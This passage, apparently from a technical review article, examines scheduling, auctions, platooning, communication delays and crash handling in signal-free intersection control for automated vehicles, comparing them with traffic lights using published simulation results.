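*Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) states the objective in terms of lateness. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the time when car *j* enters conflict area *i*, and *D*ᵢⱼ is its deadline for doing so, the program looks for the schedule that minimises

$$\max_{i,j}\ \max\,(T_{ij} - D_{ij},\ 0)$$

subject to the limits on each car's acceleration and to the rule that one car must leave an area before the next enters it. If the minimum is zero, every car can meet its deadlines and the situation is safe. If it is above zero, at least one car can't, whatever the order.

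NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as the number of cars grows, and a solver may well be quick for the few cars near a small intersection. But approaching traffic can't wait while the manager solves an unusually hard case. Zhong and colleagues found that the studies they surveyed set no time limit for the calculation, so good results in those simulations don't show that the planner would have finished in time on a road.

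### Keeping the order and smoothing the speeds

Andreas Malikopoulos, Christos Cassandras and Yue Zhang avoided the search in a 2018 paper in the journal *Automatica*. They kept the cars in the order in which they entered the controlled area, worked out an arrival time for each, and then optimised only how each car drives up to the intersection. For a car with position *x*, speed *v* and acceleration *u* that must cover a distance *X* in time *τ*, the problem is

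$$\min\ \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{\tau} u(t)^2\,dt$$

subject to

$$\dot{x} = v, \quad \dot{v} = u, \quad x(\tau) = X$$

as well as upper and lower limits on speed and acceleration and a minimum distance to the car in front. The square of the acceleration is a stand-in for energy use, and it penalises one hard stop more than a long, gentle slowdown.

As long as no limit is reached, the solution is an acceleration that changes linearly with time, *u* = *at* + *b*. A car can calculate *a* and *b* from a few equations, so a central computer doesn't need to plan its movements.

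Suppose car B from the four-tile example, which is 100 metres away and travelling at 12.5 metres per second, is assigned a time 9 seconds from now instead of 8. If it may arrive at any speed, the best plan is to start braking at 0.46 metres per second squared and gradually ease off. Few passengers would notice braking this gentle, and the car would reach the intersection at 10.4 metres per second.

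But at that speed the car takes 1.06 seconds to clear the 7-metre intersection, compared with 0.88 at full speed. If the manager requires full speed at the entrance, the car has to slow down more sharply and then speed up again, which makes the formula's measure of energy use exactly four times as high. Minimising one car's energy use therefore does not maximise the intersection's capacity. Smoothing also doesn't reduce the wasted switches, because cars still cross in order of arrival. However, a manager could use a scheduler to choose the order and let the cars choose their speeds.

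### Platoons on a repeating cycle

Another way to shrink the problem is to schedule groups of cars instead of single ones. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic*, do this with a repeating cycle, like a traffic light's. Each movement through the intersection has an invisible "phantom" micro-signal, which collects cars into a platoon and then releases them at full speed. Its cycle can be a few seconds long.

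The program chooses the cycle length *C*, the platoon size *L*ₚ for each movement *p*, the start of each movement's green, and which platoon goes first at each conflict point. Its objective is

$$\min\ \lambda C - (1-\lambda)\sum_p L_p$$

with the weight *λ* set to 0.9 in the tests, so it mostly looks for a short cycle. The main constraints are

$$L_p = q_p C, \qquad C = T_p + T_{p'} + g_1 + g_2, \qquad g_1, g_2 \ge \tau_c$$

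The first constraint makes each platoon large enough to take all the cars that arrive in one cycle at rate *q*ₚ. The second requires that, at a conflict point shared by movements *p* and *p′*, the cycle length equal the sum of the times the two platoons occupy the point and the two gaps between them. The third sets a minimum for those gaps, which was 2 seconds in the tests. Platoon sizes must be whole numbers, and the cycle can't exceed 120 seconds.

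The volume of traffic determines how far to go from taking turns towards batching. With the test settings, a car occupies a conflict point for a quarter of a second and follows the car ahead of it by one second. If two crossing movements carry 900 cars an hour each, the shortest cycle that meets all the constraints is 8 seconds, with platoons of two. At 1,250 cars an hour each, it is 17.3 seconds, with platoons of six.

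When there are too many cars to clear in one cycle, no solution satisfies the first constraint. The program then drops that constraint and puts most of the weight on throughput, which pushes the cycle to its maximum length. Movements with very little traffic would also require a long cycle, because a platoon must contain at least one car and the cycle would have to last long enough for one to arrive. Pu and colleagues therefore reserve one place per cycle for any movement whose cars arrive further apart than a set limit. This limit was 10 seconds in most tests and 30 seconds in a test with two linked intersections.

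Pu and colleagues tested the method in simulation. At a single conflict point, it handled about 2,800 cars an hour, compared with about 1,500 under rhythmic control, an earlier scheme that gives each movement its turn in a fixed pattern. At a four-way intersection, it beat an ordinary signal plan by more than 50% when every movement had its own lanes, and by 35% to 55% when cars going straight and turning right shared a lane. In a few cases, delays were slightly higher than with the signals, which the researchers attribute to the limit for quiet movements.

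The cars in these tests are all automated, their routes are known, and they never change lanes in the controlled area. They all cross the intersection at 18 metres per second (40 mph), even when turning. On a curve with a radius of 15 metres, that would require a sideways acceleration of more than 2 g, and ordinary tyres can provide about 1 g. Turning cars would have to go much more slowly and would occupy their conflict points for longer, so the gain at the single crossing, where no cars turn, is more believable than the gains at the larger intersections. The schedule also leaves out the travel time in the 100 metres or so before the intersection, where cars adjust their speed.

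### A planner that learned to draw paths

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DSIP*, use a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators rely on. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible result remains, in this case a path for one car. They didn't train the model on intersections. They took one that had already learned to produce smooth paths and steered it with a cost for each car:

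$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} + \lambda_l \mathcal{L}_{\text{lane}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{col}}$$

The four terms penalise missing the destination, straying from the lane, abrupt changes and conflicts with other cars.

The model plans a path for one car at a time, so a second program has to coordinate the cars. This program compares the paths. Where two cars would come too close, it marks that place and time as off limits and has the model plan a new path for the affected car. It repeats this until no conflicts remain. The whole procedure runs again every 0.4 seconds.

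The crossing order in DSIP results from how the program settles conflicts. DSIP doesn't search for the best order, because none of the four terms measures total delay.

Hu and colleagues tested it in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, at four-way intersections of roads with four, six and eight lanes. They used five levels of traffic, from 480 to 1,200 cars an hour in each lane going straight and half as many in the turning lanes. They ran 30 simulations of 1,000 seconds for every combination. They compared it with a fixed-time signal and with MPLight, CoLight and AttentionLight, three signal controllers that had learned by trial and error.

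In medium traffic, DSIP kept the average delay below 15 seconds, while queues at the signals kept growing. In the heaviest traffic, its cars averaged 9 to 10 metres per second, compared with less than 3 for cars at the signals. Its 450 runs produced no collision warnings and only three cases of abrupt braking. Each round of planning took an average of 7.75 milliseconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

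The speed of the computation is encouraging given the hardness results, but the reported time is an average, and a search of this kind can take far longer in a rare difficult round. The driving conditions were also ideal. Messages arrived instantly and never got lost, and the software moved each simulated car directly to its next planned position, so no car could arrive late or skid. The absence of collisions therefore shows that the plans were compatible, but not that real cars could follow them.

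The baselines were also weak. Hu and colleagues used the learned signal controllers in their existing configurations, without tuning them for these intersections, and in very heavy traffic several did worse than the fixed-time signal. They did not test any other signal-free controller, because many have no public code or are difficult to connect to SUMO. These tests therefore cannot show whether a diffusion model orders cars better than BATCH or a plain scheduler would.

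### Selling the right to go first

The methods so far treat a second of delay as equally bad for everyone. Vasirani and Ossowski note that a driver who is late for a flight would pay to save a minute and a driver on a leisurely trip wouldn't, so in their design each car adds a bid to its reservation request. The manager collects bids for a second, then takes another second to choose the winners.

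A car has no use for half of its path, so it bids for a whole bundle of tiles and times. If *b*ᵢ is the bid of car *i* and *B*ᵢ its bundle, the manager solves

$$\max \sum_i b_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i:\,(s,t) \in B_i} x_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every tile } s \text{ and time } t$$

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the car wins and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint is the familiar one that two cars can't have the same tile at the same time.

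Choosing the winners of such an auction is NP-hard too. The manager runs a random search for one second. At each step, it usually adds one of the two highest remaining bids, but occasionally an arbitrary one, and removes any bids that conflict with the one just added. It keeps the best set found so far. Vasirani and Ossowski compared this search with a 100-second one to check that one second was enough. In at least 96% of cases, the shorter search reached 95% of the value of the longer one.

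They then simulated half an hour of traffic at one intersection, with up to 832 cars and an average bid of 100 cents. High bidders typically had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Most of the benefit came from bidding slightly above average, and raising a bid beyond 1,000 cents brought almost no further benefit. A high bidder stuck behind a low bidder still has to wait, and in heavy traffic Dresner and Stone's limit on the reservation distance excludes bids from cars further back.

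The same limit protects people who bid little. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that it stops the manager from endlessly refusing a car at the edge of the intersection.

In light traffic, the auction caused about as much delay on average as first come, first served. In heavy traffic it caused more, and the manager rejected up to four times as many requests. When one bid is higher than several others combined, a single car crosses while several slow down. On fairness, Vasirani and Ossowski suggest that rich drivers would at least pay more towards the roads.

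Drivers can also game the payment rule. Winners pay what they bid, so a driver can try a low offer first and raise it only after a refusal. Economists know a payment rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy, but it requires solving the same hard problem exactly, and the manager has only a second to do so.

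## Does it beat traffic lights when every vehicle is automated?

Collision-free intersection control beats traffic lights when traffic is light, because cars no longer wait at a red light while the other street is empty. In heavy traffic, the result depends on the order in which cars cross and the kind of traffic light used for comparison. A first-come, first-served order can cause far more delay than a traffic light, even when every car is automated.

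### The original test

In 2008, Dresner and Stone simulated FCFS at an intersection with three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a 24 × 24 grid of tiles. One car in ten turned. As a benchmark, they also ran a policy that granted every request and let cars drive through each other. This still caused a little delay, because turning cars have to slow down. The average delay under FCFS never exceeded 0.35 seconds, so it was well within 1 second of the benchmark.

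The same article's traffic light results come from an older program, in which Dresner and Stone had simulated an intersection with one lane in each direction where no car could turn. The light's timing was fixed, with periods of 10, 30 or 50 seconds. The article's comparison of the light's delays with those of the three-lane FCFS intersection is therefore not like for like.

The older program allowed a fairer comparison, since Dresner and Stone also ran FCFS on the one-lane roads. When one car arrived every second, all three lights were over capacity, while FCFS with a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. But unlike many real lights, these couldn't respond to traffic.

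Traffic in the three-lane test also went no higher than about 2.5 cars a second. That is 750 cars an hour in each of the 12 lanes, slightly less than the 790 a lane could carry under the two-phase light in the earlier example. So the test shows that FCFS can nearly eliminate delay in traffic that a light could also handle, but it doesn't show how much more traffic FCFS could carry.

### A light for automated cars

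If every car is automated, the cars at a traffic light are automated too. They can follow each other closely, and they can time their approach to arrive on green at full speed. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that most earlier studies ignored these advantages. They compared three controllers, using the same cars, speeds and safety gaps for each:

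- FCFS, modified so that cars cross at full speed once they have a reservation.
- Levin and Rey's scheduler from 2017.
- A virtual traffic light with four phases. Cars learn in advance when their green will come and adjust their speed over the last 600 metres.

The simulated intersection had 12 incoming lanes with equal traffic in each. In light traffic, FCFS and the scheduler caused almost no delay, compared with up to 8 seconds at the virtual light. But when traffic rose from 2.0 to 2.1 cars a second, the average delay under FCFS jumped from 8.2 to 118.9 seconds. The scheduler reached its limit at about 3.4 cars a second. At 4.0, the highest level tested, the average delay at the virtual light was still only 14.1 seconds.

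The light does well in heavy traffic because it sends cars through in groups and so needs fewer of the long gaps between cars on crossing paths. To keep a minimum gap *s* between any two cars, Yang and colleagues lengthened each car at both ends by

$$s' = \frac{s/2}{\cos(\theta/2)} + \frac{w/2}{\tan\big((\pi-\theta)/2\big)}$$

where *θ* is the angle between the two paths and *w* the width of the car (1.8 metres). With a 1-metre gap, a 4-metre car counts as 5 metres long for the car behind it and as 7.2 metres long for a car crossing at right angles. With a 4-metre gap, the lengths are 8 and 11.5 metres. The penalty for switching between directions therefore grows with the gap, and the controllers that switch most often suffer most:

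| Minimum gap | FCFS | Scheduler | Virtual light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.0 | 3.3 | above 4.0 |
| 4 metres | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The numbers are the cars per second each controller could handle before delay rose steeply. With an 8-metre gap, the traffic light was already the best choice at 1.0 cars per second. Early automated cars would probably need the larger gaps, so phases may suit them better.

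At T-junctions, the scheduler had the lowest delay at every traffic level. A T-junction has 9 conflict points, compared with 40 at the larger intersection, so the scheduler had fewer conflicts to resolve and could plan further ahead. The traffic light did badly at T-junctions because two of its three phases served left turns from a single direction.

Some details of the test favour the virtual light. Yang and colleagues chose its cycle length for each level of traffic by trying many in simulation, although it also performed well when traffic varied repeatedly between 50% and 150% of the average. The scheduler had limited time to finish its calculations on an ordinary desktop computer, and a faster machine might let it handle more traffic.

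The virtual light depends on automation as heavily as reservations do, because its highest throughput also requires cars to follow each other very closely. At 4.0 cars a second, ten cars arrive in each lane during a 30-second cycle. Four changeovers of 3 seconds leave 18 seconds of green, or about 4.5 seconds per phase. The ten cars must then pass about 0.45 seconds apart, a quarter of the headway that Li and Prevedouros measured among human drivers.

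*Platoons of connected vehicles can double throughput in urban roads* (2015) similarly argues for keeping lights and letting connected cars cross in tight platoons, but warns that queues on short city blocks can slow the platoons and reduce the gain in throughput.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Managing connected and automated vehicles at isolated intersections*, used queueing theory to show that FCFS can't handle high demand. In their simulations, FCFS did better than a light that responds to traffic as long as traffic stayed below capacity, and a controller that optimised the crossing order did best. This agrees with the calculations of Tachet and colleagues for batches and arrival order.

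Zhang and Cassandras (2018), in *The Penetration Effect of Connected Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, simulated a controller that chooses cars' speeds to save energy. The savings grew with the share of CAVs but shrank as traffic got heavier, presumably because cars in dense traffic have less freedom to choose their speed.

### How a traffic light can win

*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) constructs three cases in which reservations do worse than a traffic light. *Modeling and Optimizing Network Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles* (Levin, 2017) works through them with numbers.

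In one case, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane side street. In six seconds, the intersection can let through six cars from the main road, two from the side street, or a mix such as three and one. For two six-second steps, cars arrive at twice the rate the intersection can handle, and then no more arrive.

| Step | Arrivals | Cars that cross with a light | Cars that cross under FCFS |
|---|---|---|---|
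| 1 | 6 main, 2 side | 6 main | 3 main, 1 side |
| 2 | 6 main, 2 side | 6 main | 3 main, 1 side |
| 3 | None | 2 side | 3 main, 1 side |
| 4 | None | 2 side | 3 main, 1 side |

A light that favours the main road makes four cars wait 12 seconds each, a total of 48 seconds. Under first-come, first-served (FCFS) control, eight cars wait 6 seconds each and four wait 12, a total of 96. Each side-street car takes up time in which three main-road cars could have crossed, but FCFS orders cars only by how long they have waited. A scheduler that minimised total delay could choose the same order as the light, so the ordering rule causes the extra delay here.

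FCFS can also break up a platoon. Suppose six cars on a main road are 24 seconds from an intersection, with another intersection halfway. They can't reserve a crossing at the farther intersection until they have passed the nearer one, when they are 12 seconds away. Two cars on a side street are due at the farther intersection at the same moment, but they have a clear 18-second approach and can book earlier. They get the reservation, and the six cars each lose 6 seconds, a total of 36. Coordinated lights would have delayed the two cars instead, for a total of 12 seconds.

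In the third case, drivers choose between a main road, which takes 80 seconds, and a local road, which takes 60. The two roads meet again at an intersection. The local road can carry 1,200 cars an hour, but 1,800 an hour want to make the trip. A light that gives the local road only 10 seconds of green in every 70 adds an average wait of nearly 30 seconds there, so drivers choose the main road and traffic flows freely.

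FCFS removes most of that wait, so everyone chooses the local road and a queue grows by 600 cars an hour. The queue forms before the fork, so drivers wait in it whichever road they choose, and the local road is still faster from there. Levin explains that to prevent this, the manager would have to delay or charge cars from the local road even when nobody is waiting on the main one.

### Six road networks in Austin

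Boyles, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Transit Demand and Routing after Autonomous Vehicle Availability*, tested FCFS reservations on models of real roads in Austin, Texas. They assumed a reaction time of 1 second for human drivers and 0.5 seconds for automated cars, so automated cars could follow more closely. The table shows average travel time per vehicle, in minutes, at full demand. "Existing controls" means fixed-time lights or, on freeways, mostly ordinary merges.

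| Network | Human drivers, existing controls | All automated, existing controls | All automated, reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street | 25.95 | 1.94 | 31.98 |
| Congress Avenue | 19.93 | 3.75 | 8.05 |
| Interstate 35 | 14.81 | 4.25 | 14.16 |
| US 290 | 8.21 | 5.99 | 5.48 |
| Mopac Expressway | 2.78 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Downtown Austin | 17.23 | 8.43 | 3.80 |

On four of the six networks, automated cars did better with the existing controls than with reservations. At Lamar and 38th Street, automated cars with reservations were even slower than human drivers with lights. Several local roads meet main roads close together there. Boyles and colleagues think that FCFS gave the local roads too much of the capacity, and that queues then backed up from one intersection to the next. At half the demand, however, reservations cut the travel time of automated cars by about a third, both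 at Lamar and 38th Street and on Congress Avenue.

On Interstate 35, most of the delay fell on cars trying to enter the freeway. Levin isn't sure why, but suggests that cars in the freeway's several lanes could submit requests faster than cars on a one-lane ramp.

Reservations helped most in downtown Austin. Letting vehicles follow each other more closely cut the average travel time there from 17.23 minutes to 8.43 with the traffic lights still in place, and replacing the lights with reservations cut it further to 3.80. Together the two changes reduced travel time by 78%. Counted this way, reservations account for about a third of the minutes saved.

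But the split depends on which change comes first. In later tests on the same network, Levin found that FCFS cut average travel time from 16.20 minutes to 8.91, apparently without closer following. Each change alone seems to roughly halve travel time.

The downtown grid suits reservations because it has many lights to replace and few of its intersections join a busy road to a quiet one. Boyles and colleagues add that drivers can avoid a congested intersection by taking a parallel street.

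The 78% figure may not hold under more realistic conditions. To simulate a whole city, the model groups conflict points into larger regions with a fixed capacity, so it doesn't check whether individual cars could pass each other without colliding. The simulated traffic lights can't respond to traffic, and Boyles and colleagues call for a comparison with adaptive ones. The number of trips is also fixed, although earlier work by Levin and Boyles found that congestion could increase overall if automated cars drove home empty to avoid parking fees.

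### Better rules and fewer conversions

Levin also tested two ordering rules that account for congestion. Backpressure, an idea from wireless networks, gives priority to cars moving from a long queue towards a short one. P0, which comes from research on signal timing, gives priority to roads with high capacity and long delays. In downtown Austin, backpressure cut the average travel time from 8.91 minutes under FCFS to 7.46, and P0 cut it to 8.01. Both rules let each manager work with local information, but neither has a proof that queues across the network will stay under control.

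*Incorporating insights from signal optimization into reservation-based intersection controls* proposes two rules based on traffic lights. WEIGHTED weights each car's delay according to how a light would be timed. PHASED imitates a light but allows some movements during red.

A city could also keep some of its lights. Patel (2019), in *Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the best mix of lights and FCFS reservations in downtown Austin, again with only automated cars. Testing every combination is impossible with hundreds of intersections, especially as drivers may change their routes after each conversion, so Patel compared three shortcuts. The first scores each intersection and converts the highest-scoring ones first, and the second estimates the scores by regression. The third is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best layouts.

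The genetic algorithm found the best layouts, but simple ranking came close with much less computing. Some layouts with reservations at fewer than half of the intersections had shorter travel times than a network with reservations at all of them. Reservations worked best in chains of neighbouring intersections along busy corridors.

Reservations did badly on Congress Avenue and at Lamar and 38th Street when traffic was heaviest, so not every busy road is a good candidate. Patel's results are also based on FCFS, and a better ordering rule might change which lights are worth keeping.

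### Doing without lanes

Automated cars might also fit more traffic into the same space by giving up lanes. Malcolm and Bogenberger (2026), in *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure*, start with the flow that a street could carry if it never stopped:

$$q_{\max} = \frac{N}{Z}$$

where *N* is the number of cars that fit side by side and *Z* the headway. With lanes, *N* is the number of lanes, so widening a street adds capacity only when there is room for another whole lane. Without lanes, *N* is an average that depends on the widths of the cars, so even a small widening can help. A 6-metre street has room for only one lane of 3.2 metres, the width that Malcolm and Bogenberger assume. But three cars of average width (1.87 metres) fit side by side in 5.8 metres if they stay 10 centimetres apart.

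Malcolm and Bogenberger then simulated intersections without lights or lanes, on streets 6 to 10 metres wide with a speed limit of 30 km/h and no pedestrians or cyclists. They compared two planners. FERSTT, which they published in 2025, searches through possible manoeuvres and encourages cars to keep right. The new planner, OptWULF, lets cars use the full width of the street. It resolves a conflict by moving a car sideways or changing its timing, whichever gives the shorter travel time.

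With FERSTT, 6-metre streets could handle about as much traffic as 9.6-metre streets with three lanes and ordinary lights, which makes them 38% narrower. OptWULF needed just over 7 metres, a saving of about 25%, but it handled lopsided traffic better than FERSTT. On 10-metre streets, OptWULF's capacity stayed nearly constant even when all the cars came from the south and west, while the capacity of FERSTT and of the traffic light fell.

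Much of the gain over ordinary lights may come from removing the lights rather than the lanes. SlotIIC, a signal-free design that keeps lanes, had about the same capacity as FERSTT on streets of similar width, although its cars crossed with gaps of 0.7 seconds instead of 1 second. The lane-free designs also need very precise steering. If cars stayed half a metre apart instead of 10 centimetres, three cars of average width would need 6.6 metres and no longer fit side by side on a 6-metre street.

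## Why does the scheme depend on central communication, and what happens when something fails?

The scheme depends on central communication because the manager's timetable is the only record of where every car will be. Cars don't react to one another inside the intersection and rely on the manager to have kept their paths apart. In Dresner and Stone's protocol, a lost request or confirmation only causes a delay. A wrong clock, or in some later designs a late reply, can put a car in the wrong place. The worst case is a car that breaks down in the middle of the intersection, which can cause a pile-up of dozens of cars if the manager doesn't react.

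### Lost messages cost time

The scheme needs little data, but the messages have to arrive on time. In the scale-model tests described below, each car exchanged about 44 bytes with the manager, less than a short text message.

In Dresner and Stone's scheme, a car treats silence as a refusal, so it asks again if either its request or the confirmation gets lost. Once the manager has sent a confirmation, it keeps the space reserved as if the car had received it, even if nobody ends up using the space. Neither loss puts two cars on the same tile. Digital signatures let the receiver recognise and discard a garbled message, which has the same effect as losing it.

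Occasional lost messages should hardly matter. Suppose the radio loses one message in ten in each direction, at random. A car travelling at 25 metres per second sends its first request 200 metres from the intersection. It then has 3.8 seconds before it must start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If it sends a request every half-second, it gets eight attempts, each with an 81% chance of producing an answer. Only about one car in 600,000 would have to brake because it received no answer.

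In practice, messages are often lost in clusters, for example when a truck blocks the signal or too many radios crowd the channel. If the radio fails completely, every car without a reservation stops at the line. This is safe, but none of those cars can cross until the radio works again.

### Late commands put cars in the wrong place

In Dresner and Stone's protocol, the car proposes its own arrival time and the manager only accepts or refuses, so a slow answer doesn't make the plan wrong about where the car will be. In *Crossroads*, Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava explain that this protection disappears when the manager tells cars how fast to drive. The manager calculates a safe speed from the position the car reported, as if the car would obey at once, but the car has moved on by the time the command arrives.

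If the car is travelling at speed *v*₀ and the command is to travel at *v*ₜ, a delay of *δ* seconds leaves it out of place by

$$e = (v_t - v_0)\,\delta$$

A delayed speed command leaves a car behind its planned position if it should have sped up, or ahead if it should have slowed down. If a command to speed up from 10 to 20 metres per second is delayed by 1.1 seconds, the car ends up 11 metres behind.

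*Crossroads+* (Khayatian, Lou and colleagues, 2019) assumes a worst-case delay of 1.1 seconds for a full-size intersection. The radio accounts for 0.1 seconds in each direction and the manager's calculation for the other 0.9, so even an instant radio link would remove less than a fifth of the delay. The manager used a simple first-come, first-served rule for that calculation. The better ordering rules described earlier need more computing and could make the delay longer.

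Clock errors have a similar effect. A car with a slow clock arrives late while its own computer shows it as on time, so Dresner and Stone's protocol has only its buffers to protect against the error. At 22.3 metres per second (50 mph), a clock error of a thousandth of a second shifts a car's position by 2 centimetres, and a tenth of a second shifts it by 2.2 metres.

### What larger buffers cost

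The simplest remedy for delay is a buffer as long as the distance a car can travel in the worst case. For the full-size example, that is

$$1.1\ \text{s} \times 22.3\ \text{m/s} = 24.5\ \text{m}$$

or about four times the length of the 6-metre vehicles that Khayatian and colleagues simulated. Without the buffer, such a vehicle clears a conflict point in 0.27 seconds. With it, the manager has to keep the point free for 1.37 seconds, five times as long.

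Khayatian and colleagues tested speed commands with this buffer in a simulation of an intersection with three lanes on each road. The method failed when traffic exceeded 0.02 cars a second (72 an hour) in each lane, because the manager could no longer find a safe speed to assign. That is less than a tenth of what each lane could carry under the traffic light in the earlier example.

Andert and colleagues had found the same problem with real hardware, using cars 57 centimetres long. Their worst delay was only 0.15 seconds, of which the manager's calculation took 0.135. At 3 metres per second, that adds 45 centimetres to each end of the car, and control and clock errors add another 8. The car then takes up about 1.6 metres, nearly three times its real length. (The paper gives 3.46 times, which doesn't match its own measurements.)

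### Making the delay predictable

Andert and colleagues' design, Crossroads, does away with the delay buffer by fixing the moment when a car acts on a command. Crossroads+ is a later version of it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The car synchronises its clock with the manager's.
2. At a set distance from the intersection, it sends its position and speed and the exact time when it measured them.
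3. The manager chooses a speed and a starting time. The starting time is the time of measurement plus the worst-case delay.
4. The car keeps its old speed until the starting time, even if the reply arrives early.
5. If no reply arrives in time, the car brakes and stops before the intersection.

The manager therefore knows where the car will be when it starts to change speed, but cars have to make contact earlier. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared, with a worst-case delay of 1 second, Khayatian and colleagues put the point of contact about 89 metres from the intersection. The car covers 20 metres during the delay and may need another 67 to stop. The remaining distance allows its speed controller to settle.

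In simulation, Crossroads+ had 36% better throughput than speed commands with a buffer, and 16% better than reservations. On scale-model cars, it beat speed commands by 15%. For the model cars, "throughput" means the number of cars divided by the total time they took to get through, so a gain reflects shorter trips, not necessarily more cars an hour. The comparison with reservations may also be unfair, because Khayatian and colleagues say they added a delay buffer to the reservation system too, although Andert and colleagues had explained two years earlier that reservations don't need one.

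Crossroads still relies on the manager's prediction of how each car will respond to a command. A headwind, a slope or an inaccurate model of the car can make that prediction wrong. In *RIM*, Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava tested a scale-model car under such disturbances and found that it entered the intersection 54 centimetres out of place, almost its own length.

In RIM, the manager assigns only an arrival time and an arrival speed. The car plans its own approach and keeps correcting it, much as Dresner and Stone's cars do once they have a reservation. On average, this made the position error 18 times smaller than with Crossroads. Throughput was 2.7 times as high, but that gain came more from turning cars, which no longer had to approach the intersection at the low speed needed for the turn.

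A car can correct for wind, but not for failed brakes. *Crossroads+* leaves breakdowns to later research.

### One car stops dead

Dresner and Stone simulated breakdowns in 2008. They chose a random point inside the intersection and drew two lines through it, one along each road. The first car to cross either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any car that touched a crashed car also crashed and stopped instantly. The simulation then ran for another 60 seconds.

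The experiments used deliberately heavy traffic. Five cars a second arrived at an intersection with three lanes in each direction, and ten a second at one with six. Both rates equal 1,500 cars an hour in each lane, near the most that the intersection manager could handle. The experiments compared three managers: one carried on as normal, one stopped granting reservations, and one stopped granting reservations and also broadcast an Emergency-Stop message. The table shows the average number of cars that crashed, including the first.

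| Manager's reaction | Three lanes | Six lanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Also broadcasts, and 60% of cars receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Also broadcasts, and all cars receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 |

When the manager did not react to the crash, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the intersection and stuck out into the approach lanes. They were programmed to ignore other vehicles in the intersection so that they could pass close to one another. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008), a short paper on the same experiment, Dresner and Stone call the system "unsuitable for deployment" without safety measures.

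Most of the improvement comes from having the manager stop granting new reservations. Cars that already have one keep coming, but after about three seconds the first cars without one stop short of the intersection. The manager can't reliably cancel existing reservations, because it can't confirm that a car has received the cancellation, and the car gains nothing by acknowledging it.

The Emergency-Stop broadcast reaches some of the cars that still hold reservations. Those that can stop before the intersection do so, and those already inside start braking for obstacles. Dresner and Stone first considered making every car stop at once, but realised that cars stopped in the intersection would be additional obstacles for the others to hit. Emergency-Stop is the only message whose loss can lead to a collision, so the manager sends it repeatedly and sends nothing else.

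The crashes also became less violent. Dresner and Stone roughly measured damage by summing the squares of the impact speeds. Halting reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and a broadcast that reached every car halved what remained.

Dresner and Stone also ran the test with human drivers making up 5% of traffic. With six lanes and the manager not reacting, 49.3 cars crashed instead of 90.9. They attribute the difference to the wider margins that human drivers require and to people watching the road ahead. But these runs also had only a third as much traffic, which could explain much of the difference.

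### Does the manager notice?

All the results in the table assume that the manager learns of the crash immediately. Dresner and Stone admit this assumption is "non-trivial". They imagine that each car has a device that signals the manager on impact, like the one that sets off an airbag. A car that stalls without hitting anything might not trigger the device.

When the manager reacted five seconds late, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted at once but no car received the broadcast. For short delays, each second did about as much harm as an extra 20% of cars missing the message, and the two effects were additive.

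The manager could also check whether a car has reported leaving the intersection, but that report is optional, and it takes time to tell that one is missing. According to Khayatian and colleagues, Rachel Dedinsky and others proposed a system in 2019 that uses cameras to detect cars disobeying the manager and broadcasts a warning.

### Would travel be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone argue that it would, even if no car received the broadcast. They assume that an accident today involves one vehicle. If an incident in their system involves 3.23, the number of incidents has to fall by about 70% for the two to break even. A 2002 report for the Federal Highway Administration blamed driver error for more than 95% of accidents. If automation prevented all of those, the number of crashed vehicles per accident today would fall from 1 to

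$$0.05 \times 3.23 = 0.16$$

which is where their estimate of "over 80%" fewer collisions comes from.

Counting one vehicle per accident is cautious, since a crash between crossing cars involves at least two. The calculation also assumes, more generously, that automated cars make no mistakes of their own, that they break down no more often than cars do now, and that the manager detects every incident immediately. If it never detected any, the same calculation would give 0.05 × 90.9, or about 4.5 times as many crashed vehicles as today.

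By this arithmetic, the safety gain disappears if the average incident involves 20 cars. The average would reach 20 at the six-lane intersection if the manager completely missed about one incident in five. Dresner and Stone's experiment strongly supports including an emergency reaction, but the 80% figure depends mostly on assumptions they didn't test.

### When the manager fails or receives false messages

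Each intersection has its own manager, so a failure blocks only that intersection. If the manager stops responding, cars that hold reservations can still cross safely and the others wait. A manager that restarted with an empty timetable would be more dangerous, because it could reassign space that approaching cars had already reserved. It would need to refuse all requests until the old reservations had expired.

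Human drivers can take turns when a traffic light loses power, but cars that need a reservation to enter the intersection can do so only if their designers add a backup rule that works without the manager.

False messages are a separate problem. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that its contents are true. A registered car could reserve space it doesn't intend to use, or send so many requests that others can't get through. These tricks mainly cause delay. A forged confirmation would be far more serious, because the car that received it would enter the intersection and ignore the cars around it. The manager's signing keys therefore need at least as much protection as its timetable.

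*6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, a survey of vehicle communication (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar risk when cars share what their sensors detect, because one malicious message could mislead every car that uses it. The survey cites a defence in which a car checks that several others agree before relying on their data. A car at an intersection with one manager can't do this because it has no second source to compare.

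### Doing without a manager

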